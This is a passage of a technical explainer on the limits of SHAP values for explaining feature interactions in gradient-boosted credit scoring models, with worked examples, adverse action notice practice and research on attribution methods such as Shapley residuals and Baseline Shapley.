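# Limits of SHAP for explaining feature interactions in gradient-boosted credit models

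## Boosted trees, credit decisions and SHAP values

A credit scoring model uses an applicant's record of past borrowing to estimate how likely they are to default. Many lenders now build these models from gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Such models tend to predict default better than the older regression scorecards, but they have no table of weights where a loan officer could look up how much a high card balance affects the score. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a common substitute for that table. It divides an applicant's score among the features, giving each one a single number. In a tree model, the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another, but a list with one number per feature doesn't show these interactions separately.

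### From a credit record to a decision

Credit models take most of their inputs from credit bureau files. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), written by the US nonprofit FinRegLab from discussions with large banks, lists the usual inputs: payment history, utilization (the share of available credit in use), length of credit history, mix of accounts, and recent credit applications. A model receives these as columns of numbers, such as utilization of 85 percent, a file age of two years, one late payment and four inquiries (requests by lenders to see the file).

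The model's raw output is a log-odds score, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of default. A 10 percent chance of default gives a score of −2.20 and a 20 percent chance gives −1.39. A higher score means more risk, the reverse of a FICO score. Log-odds are convenient because a model can add corrections to them and the result always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

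Boosting builds the score in steps. Suppose that one in ten past borrowers defaulted. The procedure starts everyone at −2.20 and compares each borrower's outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) with the predicted probability. For a borrower who defaulted the error is 0.9, and for one who repaid it is −0.1. The procedure then fits a small tree to these errors. The tree sorts borrowers into groups with similar errors and attaches a correction to each group. After adding a fraction of that correction to every score, the procedure recomputes the errors and fits the next tree. XGBoost, the best-known software for this, can generate thousands of trees in sequence. The finished model is a plain sum:

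$$f(x) = b + t_1(x) + t_2(x) + \dots + t_T(x)$$

Here b is the starting score and each t is one tree's correction for the record x. An applicant whose corrections add up to 1.10 has a final score of −1.10, which corresponds to a default probability of 25 percent.

Lenders use a cutoff to turn the score into a decision. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, write the rule as decline when f(x) > c. With c at −1.50, or about 18 percent, the lender declines the applicant at −1.10. Many lenders also add fixed policy rules or a human review, but the score determines most decisions.

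### How a tree joins two features

The model adds its trees' outputs to get the log-odds score, so any joint effect of two features on that score must arise inside a single tree. For example, a tree might split first on file age and then, on both branches, on utilization. The corrections in its four leaves are invented for illustration.

| | Utilization up to 50% | Utilization above 50% | Effect of high utilization |
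|---|---|---|---|
| File under 2 years old | +0.1 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| File 2 years or older | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

High utilization adds 0.8 to the score of someone with a young file and 0.2 to the score of someone with an old one. The difference of 0.6 is the interaction, the part of the score that arises only from the two features together. Two splits in a row do not guarantee an interaction. If the +0.9 were +0.3, high utilization would add 0.2 for both young and old files, and the tree would be additive.

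Lenders want trees because they can capture interactions like these. For example, FinRegLab notes that a recent missed payment on a credit line may be a much weaker sign of default when the borrower rarely uses that line. Interactions can also reverse the direction of a characteristic's effect. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated a credit bureau in which file age raises or lowers risk depending on utilization. Standard scorecard values, which rate each characteristic across the whole population, often missed this effect.

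The depth of the trees limits how many features can act jointly. An applicant reaches a leaf by passing every test on the path to it, so a leaf's contribution is its correction multiplied by a yes-or-no indicator for each test. A path in a tree of depth D has at most D tests, so each leaf can combine at most D features. The whole tree may use more than D features across its branches, and the full model may use all of them. But the model adds the trees together and never multiplies their indicators, so a model made of depth-3 trees contains no joint effect of four features. It can still contain many joint effects of two or three features, since fifty features form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. These limits apply to the log-odds score. Converting that score to a probability is nonlinear, so even a purely additive model shows some interaction on the probability scale.

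### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied it to model predictions under the name SHAP, which divides a model's score among its features.

The rule needs a value v(S) for every set S of features: the model's average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others count as absent. A reference, meaning a comparison record or group of records, supplies the values for absent features; analysts do this in several ways, which can give different answers. With every feature absent, v(∅) is the reference score. With every feature present, v is the applicant's own score. Between these two points the features enter one at a time, and each receives the change in score that its entry causes. That change may depend on which features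 entered earlier, so the rule averages over all possible orders. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, give the share of feature i, out of a set N of M features, as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change when feature i joins the features in S. The fraction is the proportion of all M! orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

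The case for this formula over some other way of sharing rests on its axioms. Lundberg and colleagues state three:

- Local accuracy: the shares, together with the reference score, add up to the model's output for that applicant.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the record being explained gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature has a larger effect, that feature's share does not fall.

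Of the methods that explain a score as a sum of one number per feature, only the Shapley value satisfies all three properties. An earlier heuristic for trees, which credits features in the single order in which the tree splits on them, violates consistency. Lundberg and colleagues showed this with two toy trees that predict illness from cough and fever. The second tree gave cough an additional effect of its own, yet the heuristic assigned cough less credit there than in the first.

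Game theorists usually list the axioms a little differently, and two of theirs, symmetry and additivity, matter for credit models. Under symmetry, two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get equal shares. Under additivity, the shares for a sum of models are the sums of the shares for each model, so software can explain a boosted model one tree at a time.

A calculation with two features shows the mechanics. Let a model start at −3.0, add 1.2 if utilization is above 50 percent, and add 0.7 if the file is under two years old. It has no interaction. The reference is a record with low utilization and an old file, at −3.0. The applicant has high utilization and a young file, and so scores −1.1. The four values are:

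- neither feature present: −3.0
- utilization only: −1.8
- file age only: −2.3
- both: −1.1

If utilization enters first, it moves the score from −3.0 to −1.8, a change of 1.2. If it enters second, it moves the score from −2.3 to −1.1, also a change of 1.2. Utilization's SHAP value is the average of the two changes, 1.2. File age contributes 0.7 in either order. In an additive model the order never matters, and each SHAP value is the feature's own effect, measured from the reference.

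The two shares sum to 1.9, exactly the distance from −3.0 to −1.1. That equality holds for every model, additive or not:

$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M = f(x) - v(\varnothing)$$

SHAP values divide the gap between the model's output for an applicant and a reference output among the features. A value of 1.2 for utilization means that utilization accounts for 1.2 log-odds units of that gap. A feature on which the applicant looks safer than the reference can have a negative value, which offsets part of the positive values of other features.

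### How TreeSHAP computes the values

Applying the Shapley formula directly requires a value for every subset of features, and a hundred features have about 10^30 subsets. For most types of model, analysts use a random sample of subsets and accept some noise. TreeSHAP computes the exact answer for tree models.

TreeSHAP follows the applicant down the tree. When a split uses a present feature, the algorithm takes the applicant's branch. When the feature is absent, it takes both branches and weights each by the proportion of training records that went that way. Suppose that, in the small tree above, 30 percent of the training records had files under two years old. With high utilization present and file age absent, the value is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × (−0.2) = 0.13. If file age is instead present and young, and utilization is absent, the weights come only from the records on the young-file branch.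 If 40 percent of those had high utilization, the value is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

The other part avoids repeating this walk for every subset. TreeSHAP goes through the tree once and tracks the proportion of all subsets that would flow into each branch, with a separate tally for each subset size because the fraction in the Shapley formula depends on size. At each leaf, the tallies determine how much that leaf's correction counts toward each feature on the path. For T trees with at most L leaves each, the direct method takes time proportional to T·L·2^M, and TreeSHAP takes time proportional to T·L·D². TreeSHAP's running time therefore grows with the square of the depth, which is usually small, instead of exponentially with the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues report that a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features takes 0.08 seconds to explain.

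*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up paper, packaged the algorithm as TreeExplainer and compared it with sampling methods that work on any model. For one medical dataset with 333 features, low-noise estimates by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time. Speed matters to a lender that has to explain every application it declines. Exactness matters too, because the same record, model and reference always produce the same list. However, exact arithmetic does not establish whether one number per feature is the right thing to compute.

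### From SHAP values to the reasons for a denial

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that turns down an applicant to give or offer a statement of the principal reasons. This adverse action notice is also required for some other unfavorable steps, such as closing an account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender whose model uses hundreds of features therefore has to explain its decision with a very short list of reasons.

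FinRegLab describes one common way of getting there. The lender picks a reference group, often approved applicants, and computes each feature's share of the gap between the applicant and that group. It then adds up the shares of features that belong to the same plain-language reason, sorts the reasons by size and prints the top four or five. In the worked example, the eight largest SHAP values of a declined applicant look like this:

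| Feature | SHAP value | Reason on the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments on bank cards, last 30 days | 0.20 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Late payments on retail cards, last 30 days | 0.20 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Late payments on bank cards, last 90 days | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Late payments on retail cards, last 90 days | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Utilization today | 0.10 | Utilization too high |
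| Total unsecured credit outstanding | 0.10 | Unsecured balances too high |
| Bankruptcies, last 5 years | 0.10 | Recent bankruptcies |
| Average utilization, last 6 months | 0.10 | Utilization too high |

Without grouping, the top four reasons would all be versions of late card payments. Grouping brings delinquencies to 0.70 and utilization to 0.20, which leaves room on the notice for unsecured balances and the bankruptcy, at 0.10 each. The values within a group can be added because SHAP values are parts of one total.

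Some procedures group the features before dividing the gap. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine one that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed and the company later sought to patent. It groups related features into factors, switches each factor as a whole from its values in one approved reference record to the applicant's values, and averages the effect over all possible orders of switching. Attribution against a single fixed record is called Baseline Shapley. Here too, the factors with the largest shares become the reasons. Both procedures produce a ranked list of single items, with no entry for a combination of items.

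### How many lenders work this way

The evidence on adoption is patchy but suggests that lenders are making more use of machine learning. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) calls XGBoost one of the most popular machine-learning techniques for credit underwriting. The 2026 framework, whose working group included Citibank, JP Morgan Chase, Fifth Third and Synchrony, reports that a growing number of banks are comfortable with machine learning in underwriting, but that logistic regression, the basis of the traditional scorecard, is still widely used.

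In 2025, European supervisors held workshops with 13 banks that had reported using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, found that the banks relied mainly on tree-based models for credit scoring, but warned against generalising from so small a sample. According to ECB Banking Supervision's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring, about 67 percent of the large banks that reported having such a system in production. That implies roughly 15 of the 110 banks in the supervisors' 2024 data had one. Several of the 13 ran the new models alongside their older tools.

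A broader survey gives a higher but less reliable figure. Forrester Consulting surveyed 1,195 decision makers in eleven countries in July 2025 for Experian, a credit bureau that sells such models. According to notes from an event held by the SME Finance Forum (2026), just over a third of organisations had advanced machine learning, such as XGBoost, in credit risk, and 44 percent used at least one explainability technique. The sample included telecoms companies and excluded the United States.

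The best evidence of SHAP's adoption is qualitative. FinRegLab reports that lenders have increasingly shifted to Shapley values, including the estimators in the open-source SHAP library, and that they often apply a tree-specific version to XGBoost models. Some lenders had earlier tried fitting a simple regression to approximate the complex model and explaining the regression instead, but practitioners now widely regard this method as too inaccurate for adverse action notices. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that the credit-scoring literature also increasingly pairs tree ensembles with SHAP.

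## Why one number per feature hides an interaction

SHAP divides each joint effect of a group of features equally among those features and adds each share to the feature's own effect. The values still add up to the correct total, but a reader can't separate the shares from the features' own effects using the SHAP values alone.

### How joint effects enter a SHAP value

Start from the reference score v(∅) and let one feature, i, take the applicant's value while the others stay absent. The score changes by m({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅), which is the main effect of i. Now let two features, i and j, take the applicant's values. If they do not interact, the score changes by the sum of their main effects. Anything left over is their joint contribution:

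$$m(\{i,j\}) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

For three features, the joint contribution is the change they produce together, minus their three main effects and the joint contributions of the three pairs. Continuing up to the full set of features turns the gap between applicant and reference into a sum with one term for each nonempty set S:

$$f(x) - v(\varnothing) = \sum_{S \neq \varnothing} m(S)$$

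Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) applies them to a loan applicant who has no checking account and a poor credit history. When both features improve, the pair's joint contribution is the part of the score improvement that comes from neither change alone.

In the small tree above, the reference is an old file with low utilization, which scores −0.4. A young file alone raises the score to 0.1, a main effect of 0.5. High utilization alone raises it to −0.2, a main effect of 0.2. Both together raise it to 0.9, a change of 1.3, so the joint contribution is 1.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6.

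The SHAP value of a feature is the sum of these terms over all sets that contain it, each divided by the size of the set:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) recommends this form to newcomers as more intuitive than the usual definition. The proof is short. SHAP adds the features in a random order and credits each with the resulting change in score. The contribution m(S) becomes part of the score only once every member of S is present, so the last member to enter receives all of it. Each member is equally likely to be last, with probability 1/|S|, so its average share over all orders is m(S)/|S|.

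In the small tree, file age gets 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and utilization gets 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, where each 0.3 is half of the interaction. With more features, each SHAP value includes half of every pair effect that involves the feature, a third of every three-way effect, and so on. In *Explanation of Machine Learning Models of Colon Cancer Using SHAP*, Nohara, Inoguchi and colleagues (2022) write out a three-feature model in which x interacts with both y and z. The SHAP value of x is its main effect plus half of each interaction, and they conclude that SHAP values can't show whether a contribution comes from a main effect or an interaction.

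Two features have three contributions (two main effects and one interaction) but only two SHAP values. With fifty features, a model made of depth-3 trees can have up to 20,875 nonzero main effects, pair effects and three-way effects, which SHAP compresses into fifty numbers. Many different sets of contributions must therefore produce the same SHAP values.

### Three models with the same SHAP values

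Let A equal 1 if an applicant has a short file and 0 otherwise, and let B equal 1 for high utilization and 0 otherwise. The reference record has neither problem. Consider three models:

- Additive: the score is −3 + 2A + 2B.
- Both needed: the score is −3 + 4AB, so it rises only when the two problems occur together.
- Either enough: the score is −3, plus 4 if at least one problem is present.

In all three models, the reference scores −3, a default probability of about 5 percent, and an applicant with both problems scores 1, or about 73 percent. In the additive model, each feature adds 2 whenever it enters. In the second model, the first feature to enter adds nothing and the other adds 4. In the third, the first adds 4 and the other adds nothing. A SHAP value averages these contributions over the two possible orders, so each feature gets 2 in all three models.

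Now suppose that the applicant pays down the card balances, so that B becomes 0.

| Model | m(A) | m(B) | m(A,B) | SHAP values | Score after correcting one feature | Default probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 and 2 | −1 | 27% |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 and 2 | −3 | 5% |
| Either enough | 4 | 4 | −4 | 2 and 2 | 1 | 73% |

Paying down the balances lowers the score by 2 in the first model, by 4 in the second and not at all in the third. With a cutoff of −1.50, it would win approval only under the second model. The same figures apply if the applicant keeps the balances and waits for the file to age, because the two features enter each model in the same way.

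These models belong to a larger family. For any number t, we can subtract t/2 from each main effect of the additive model and give the pair a joint contribution of t, and the SHAP values stay at 2 and 2. Setting t to 4 gives the second model, and setting it to −4 gives the third. Correcting one feature lowers the score by 2 + t/2, which can be any number. If t is −8, the score would rise by 2 when the applicant paid down the balances, even though utilization has a positive SHAP value.

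Correcting feature i removes each contribution m(S) involving i in full, while i's SHAP value includes only the fraction 1/|S| of each. The amount removed always equals the SHAP value when i has no interactions. Otherwise, the two are equal only if the parts that SHAP credits to other features happen to cancel.

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, give a similar pair of models with three features, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃. If the features are independent and average zero, a record with all three at 1 gets SHAP values of 1, 1 and 1 from both models. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, argue that for the second model, equal values make sense as an account of how much each feature contributed to the prediction, but not as a description of the model, where changing x₂ or x₃ has twice the impact of changing x₁. They propose crediting x₂ and x₃ jointly,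 as a group. In a boosted credit model such groups could become very large, because if utilization interacts with file age and file age with inquiries, all three end up in one group.

A joint effect can also cancel a main effect completely. Kumar and colleagues imagine an admissions model that uses only gender (g = −1 for men and 1 otherwise) and department (d = 1 or −1). It scores each applicant as g + d − 2dg and admits anyone who scores above zero. A woman applying to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man applying to the same department scores 2 and is admitted. If both features average zero, her SHAP value for gender is 0, because half of the joint effect of −2 cancels the main effect of 1. A SHAP value of zero therefore does not prove that the model did not use the feature.

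The same thing happens in models trained on real data. Kumar and colleagues fitted a decision tree of depth 3 to predict whether an office was occupied from light and hour of day. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.991 (1 is a perfect ranking). In one case, the average predicted probability was 0.24. Knowing only the light reading raised it to 0.40. Knowing only the hour raised it from 0.24 to 0.25, and adding the light reading then lowered it to 0.01. Light therefore had an effect of +0.16 when added first and −0.24 when added second. Its SHAP value, the average of the two, was −0.04. The joint contribution of light and hour was −0.40, ten times as large as light's SHAP value.

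### Why exact calculation does not help

All of these SHAP values are exact. TreeSHAP removes sampling error for tree models, and a larger sample would only bring an estimate closer to 2, the value that all three credit models share. In the paper that introduced TreeExplainer, Lundberg and colleagues acknowledged that giving each feature a single number combines main and interaction effects. They also proposed SHAP interaction values, which give each pair of features its own number. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) likewise notes that individual Shapley values cannot be used to assess synergies or redundancies among features.

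Choosing a different reference changes v(S), and with it every m(S), but SHAP still divides whatever joint effects remain.

An unequal split does not solve the problem either. Belahcen and Mussard object that equal shares do not reflect how an interaction builds up as the features move from their old values to their new ones. They argue that if a clean credit history helps only once the applicant has a checking account, the account should get a larger share of the interaction. Their method gives it one, and on German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants, this changed the priority ranking of features in 12.3 percent of cases. But if a lender adds the new shares into one total per feature, it still has only two numbers for a pair's three contributions.

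### What SHAP dependence plots show

Analysts can see signs of interaction by comparing many applicants. A SHAP dependence plot has one dot per applicant, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In an additive model, all applicants with the same credit utilization have the same SHAP value for it, so the dots form a single curve. In a model with interactions, the SHAP value also depends on the applicant's other features, so the dots spread out vertically.

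Lundberg and colleagues found this pattern in a model of mortality risk fitted to data from 14,407 people. Among the many people with a systolic blood pressure of 180, the SHAP value for that reading varied with age, because the model added more risk for high blood pressure in younger people. Nohara and colleagues fitted boosted trees to the records of 29,080 hospital patients to predict colon cancer. Among patients with a bilirubin level of 1.2 mg/dl, the SHAP values for bilirubin ranged from −0.4 to −0.2. After the researchers removed the interaction terms, nearly all the values were close to −0.3.

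If three-way and larger effects are negligible, the height of a dot in a SHAP dependence plot is the main effect plus half the sum of the pair effects. The vertical spread therefore understates the interactions by half, so a range of 0.2 in SHAP values means the sum of the pair effects varies by 0.4. The plot does not identify the other feature in the interaction, so analysts usually color the dots by a second feature and look for a pattern. This works best when the feature interacts mainly with one other. By default, TreeSHAP weights branches by how many training records reach them, so correlated features can produce some vertical spread even if the model is additive.

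None of this shows an analyst how to split one applicant's SHAP value. An applicant with a short file and high utilization has a SHAP value of 2 for file age in all three credit models. The plots for file age differ only in the dots for applicants with a short file and low utilization, whose value is 2 in the additive model, 0 in the second model and 4 in the third. A lender with the full plot could therefore tell the models apart, but an applicant who sees only their own SHAP values could not. Even on the full plot, a dot in the middle of its column doesn't prove that interactions played no part for that applicant, because a joint effect of +0.5 with one feature and another of −0.5 with a second would cancel out.

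### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues proposed a way to detect when one number is not enough to describe a feature's effect on a single prediction. Their method uses the changes in score from adding the feature to each possible set of the other features. If the changes are all equal, one number describes the feature's effect completely. If they differ, the Shapley residual measures what that number misses.

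To define it, they treat each set of features as a corner of a cube with M dimensions. An edge joins two sets that differ by one feature. For feature i, the vector ∇ᵢv records the change in score on every edge where i enters, and zero on all other edges. A least-squares fit then finds the function vᵢ on the corners whose differences along the edges come closest to that vector. The SHAP value of i is the difference in vᵢ between the full set and the empty set, and the residual is the part that the fit leaves over:

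$$r_i = \nabla_i v - \nabla v_i$$

The residual is zero exactly when the feature adds the same amount to every set. Groups of features also have residuals. In the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the residual of x₁ is zero, those of x₂ and x₃ are not, and that of the group {x₂, x₃} is zero, so x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other.

For their experiments, Kumar and colleagues reduced each residual to its length, scaled to make cases comparable. This measures how strongly a feature interacts but drops the direction. Of the three credit models, the additive one has a residual of zero, as it should. The other two have residuals of the same length because their entries differ only in sign. Yet correcting one feature lowers the score by 4 in one of these models and doesn't change it in the other. A large residual is a good reason to distrust a SHAP value, but its length doesn't show which way the value misleads.

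Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, raised two objections. First, the residuals average to zero over all orders of entry, so they can't serve as an additive part of a SHAP value. A lender could not use them to report how much of a SHAP value of 2 came from interaction. Second, when SHAP fills in absent features from their statistical relationship with the known ones, the residual mixes interactions in the model with correlation in the data, and the two can offset each other. For example, the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ has an interaction, but for a record with both features at 1, the residual is exactly zero if the features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5.

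The second objection does not apply to residuals that fill in absent features independently of the known ones. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for these residuals, a feature that enters the model additively has a zero residual. Computation is a bigger obstacle for lenders. The calculation needs the score for every subset of features, which limits it to about 20 or 30 features, with residual vectors of a million to a billion entries. Many credit models use far more features. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) study language, speech and image models. They say exact residuals require too much computation for large inputs and measure interactions between pairs instead. Kumar and colleagues also caution that people may find residuals as hard to interpret as SHAP values, and they did not test whether the warning improves decisions.

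### What attributions can establish about a model

The three credit models are a small case of a more general result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, for moderately rich classes of models, any complete and linear attribution method can do no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves, such as whether changing a feature would improve an applicant's outcome. Neural networks easily meet the richness condition. Completeness is another name for local accuracy, and linearity extends additivity to weighted sums of models. SHAP has both properties.

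This already matters for trees of depth 2, which can represent every model in the family with joint contribution t. If utilization has a SHAP value of 2, paying down the balances could lower the score, raise it or leave it unchanged. Knowing more about the model narrows the range. If the lender has constrained the score never to fall when utilization rises, paying down the balances cannot raise the score. In a model with two features, correcting one of them must then lower the score by between zero and twice that feature's SHAP value. Here the range is 0 to 4, and the second and third models give the two extremes.

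The theorem limits what someone can infer from the attribution alone, but a lender that can run the model can test a change directly. To learn how the score would change if utilization fell to 30 percent, the lender can edit that entry in the applicant's record and compute the score again. The paper recommends this approach of defining the question first and then querying the model.

Enouen and Liu replied by proving that SHAP can settle every hypothesis about a class of models if and only if none of those models contains an interaction. They also turned this condition into a practical check. A lender trains an additive model on the same data as the boosted trees. If the additive model matches the trees' accuracy or reproduces their predictions, SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it does neither, the lender should be wary of them.

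Checking whether an additive model can reproduce the boosted model's predictions is a better test for interactions than comparing the two models' accuracy. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people, so equal accuracy does not prove that the boosted model has no interactions. Even predictions that match closely on average could hide large interactions for a small group of applicants, who may be the ones asking for an explanation.

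In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider someone who knows what kind of model is in use and sees one prediction. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the range of predictions the model could make for other people. Exact SHAP values are informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth. The researchers see this as a limit on any explanation of a single prediction from an arbitrarily complex model, and they prove similar results for several other methods.

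The theorem concerns a single tree, but boosted credit models usually add together many shallow trees. The sum of a thousand depth-3 trees can be a function that only a far deeper tree could reproduce, so using shallow trees does not guarantee that the model's SHAP values are informative.

A different impossibility result concerns correlated features and holds even without interactions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. Bank card payments over 30 days late and over 90 days late could be such a pair. Which of the two ranks higher is then effectively random. Caraker and colleagues address this by averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. Averaging can steady the ranking,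 but each SHAP value still contains its share of the joint effects.

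## The case for dividing joint effects among features

When a lender turns down an applicant, it has to explain one number, the gap between that applicant's score and a score it would have approved. One view is that the lender only needs to divide this gap completely and fairly among the features, without listing interactions separately. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, by Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2022), gives the fullest statement of this view. The bank later sought to patent the paper's procedure.

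In an additive model the division is obvious, because each feature's share is the change in its own term between the two records. Interactions make the division harder because part of the gap comes from two features jointly. Nair and colleagues derive a rule for two features from scratch, then show that it is a case of the Shapley value.

### The rule for two features

Here d denotes the declined applicant's values and a denotes those of the approved reference. Mixing the two records gives four combinations, which form the corners of a rectangle. In the small tree used earlier, the applicant has a young file and high utilization, and the reference has an old file and low utilization.

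| | Applicant's utilization (high) | Reference's utilization (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's file age (young) | f(d₁, d₂) = 0.9 | f(d₁, a₂) = 0.1 |
| Reference's file age (old) | f(a₁, d₂) = −0.2 | f(a₁, a₂) = −0.4 |

Two routes lead along the edges from the declined corner to the approved one. If file age changes first, it accounts for 0.9 − (−0.2) = 1.1. If utilization changes first, file age accounts for only 0.1 − (−0.4) = 0.5. Without an interaction the two figures would be equal. Since they differ, Nair and colleagues take their average:

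$$E_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[f(d_1,d_2) - f(a_1,d_2)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(d_1,a_2) - f(a_1,a_2)\bigr]$$

This gives file age 0.8 and utilization 0.5, the same shares as before. Each route covers the whole gap of 1.3, so the two shares add up to 1.3.

The rule gives a simple formula for a linear model with a product term, f = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂. With x₂ held fixed, moving x₁ from a₁ to d₁ changes the score by (b₁ + b₁₂x₂)(d₁ − a₁). Averaging over the two values of x₂ gives

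$$E_1 = (d_1 - a_1)\left[b_1 + b_{12}\,\frac{d_2 + a_2}{2}\right]$$

and E₂ has the same form with the indices swapped. Each feature's share is its change multiplied by its slope, with the other feature set halfway between the two records. A feature with the same value in both records gets nothing, however strongly it interacts with others.

A product term can be split unequally between its features. Suppose the score is x₁x₂, and x₁ goes from 0 in the reference to 1 in the applicant while x₂ goes from 1 to 3. The scores differ by 3, and the formula assigns 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. Because x₂ is already 1 in the reference, x₁ has a main effect of 1. The remaining 2 is the joint contribution, and each feature gets half of it.

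With three features, the rectangle becomes a cube with eight corners and six routes. A feature's change gets a weight of one third when the other two features both have the applicant's values, one third when both have the reference's values, and one sixth in each of the two mixed cases.

### The general case is Baseline Shapley

For any number of features, averaging over all routes gives the Shapley formula with the value function

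$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, a_{N \setminus S})$$

Features in S keep the applicant's values and the rest take the reference's. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) named this method Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They pointed out that Shapley's uniqueness theorem applies only after v is chosen, and that researchers had chosen it in many ways, with very different results.

They proved a uniqueness theorem that covers the model itself. Apart from minor technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that combines linearity and symmetry, both described earlier, with three more properties:

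- Dummy: a feature that the model never uses gets zero.
- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units, such as dollars to thousands of dollars, leaves its share unchanged.
- Demand monotonicity: if the score never falls as a feature rises, a higher value for the applicant never lowers that feature's share.

The dummy property matters for denial notices because the official commentary on Regulation B limits the reasons to factors that the lender actually considered or scored. Sundararajan and Najmi tested the property on a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten features. A Shapley method that filled in absent features from similar patients gave nonzero values to the seven unused features, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

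A different set of axioms would lead to a different division. If the score is (x₁ + x₂)³, the reference is zero and an applicant has values 5 and 1, the gap is 216. Baseline Shapley gives 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the slope of the score along a straight line from the reference to the applicant, gives 180 and 36. The joint contribution is 90, which Baseline Shapley splits 45–45 and Integrated Gradients splits 55–35. Sundararajan and Najmi show that Integrated Gradients is also unique, under axioms that replace demand monotonicity with proportionality.

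The choice is easier for boosted trees because a tree's output is flat except where it jumps, which leaves no useful slope to add up. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), also at Wells Fargo, recommended Baseline Shapley for this reason in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*. They showed that the two methods agree on additive models with smooth terms and on simple products of features.

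### The simulated credit-card study

To demonstrate their procedure, Nair and colleagues simulated 50,000 credit card accounts and recorded whether each defaulted within 18 months. Each of the ten features had the same distribution as in real credit bureau data, but the researchers made up the correlations between features and the features' relationship with default.

Their model was a neural network, not a boosted tree. They constrained it so that predicted risk could only rise with each of five measures of past-due debt and credit inquiries, and could only fall with credit age. The constraints did not reduce accuracy. The area under the ROC curve on test data was 0.797, against 0.787 for an unconstrained network.

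The lender in the example declines anyone whose default probability exceeds 25 percent. Applicant 1 has a probability of 29.4 percent and applicant 2 has 85.8 percent. Both are compared with a reference, a favorable approved profile with a probability of 1.6 percent, so the gaps to explain are 3.241 and 5.914 in log-odds. Nair and colleagues first divided each gap among the ten features, then grouped the correlated features and divided it again.

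| Group | Applicant 1, separate features | Applicant 1, as a group | Applicant 2, separate features | Applicant 2, as a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit age | 1.928 | 1.925 | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Past-due accounts and amount | 0 | 0 | 1.850 + 0.984 + 1.712 = 4.546 | 4.476 |
| Inquiries | 1.010 + 0.186 = 1.196 | 1.173 | 0 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.112 − 0.008 = 0.104 | 0.126 | 0.028 − 0.201 = −0.173 | −0.328 |
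| Utilization | 0.001 + 0.012 = 0.013 | 0.018 | −0.001 − 0.024 = −0.025 | −0.018 |

After grouping, the explanations are short. Credit age accounts for 59 percent of applicant 1's gap and inquiries for 36 percent. For applicant 2, past-due debt accounts for 76 percent and credit age for 30 percent, with small negative shares for balances and utilization.

The study is a fairly weak test of how to divide interactions. The researchers looked for interacting pairs and found two: the two utilization measures and the two balance measures. Each pair falls within a single group, so the grouped division never had to split an interaction between different reasons.

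### Why group before dividing

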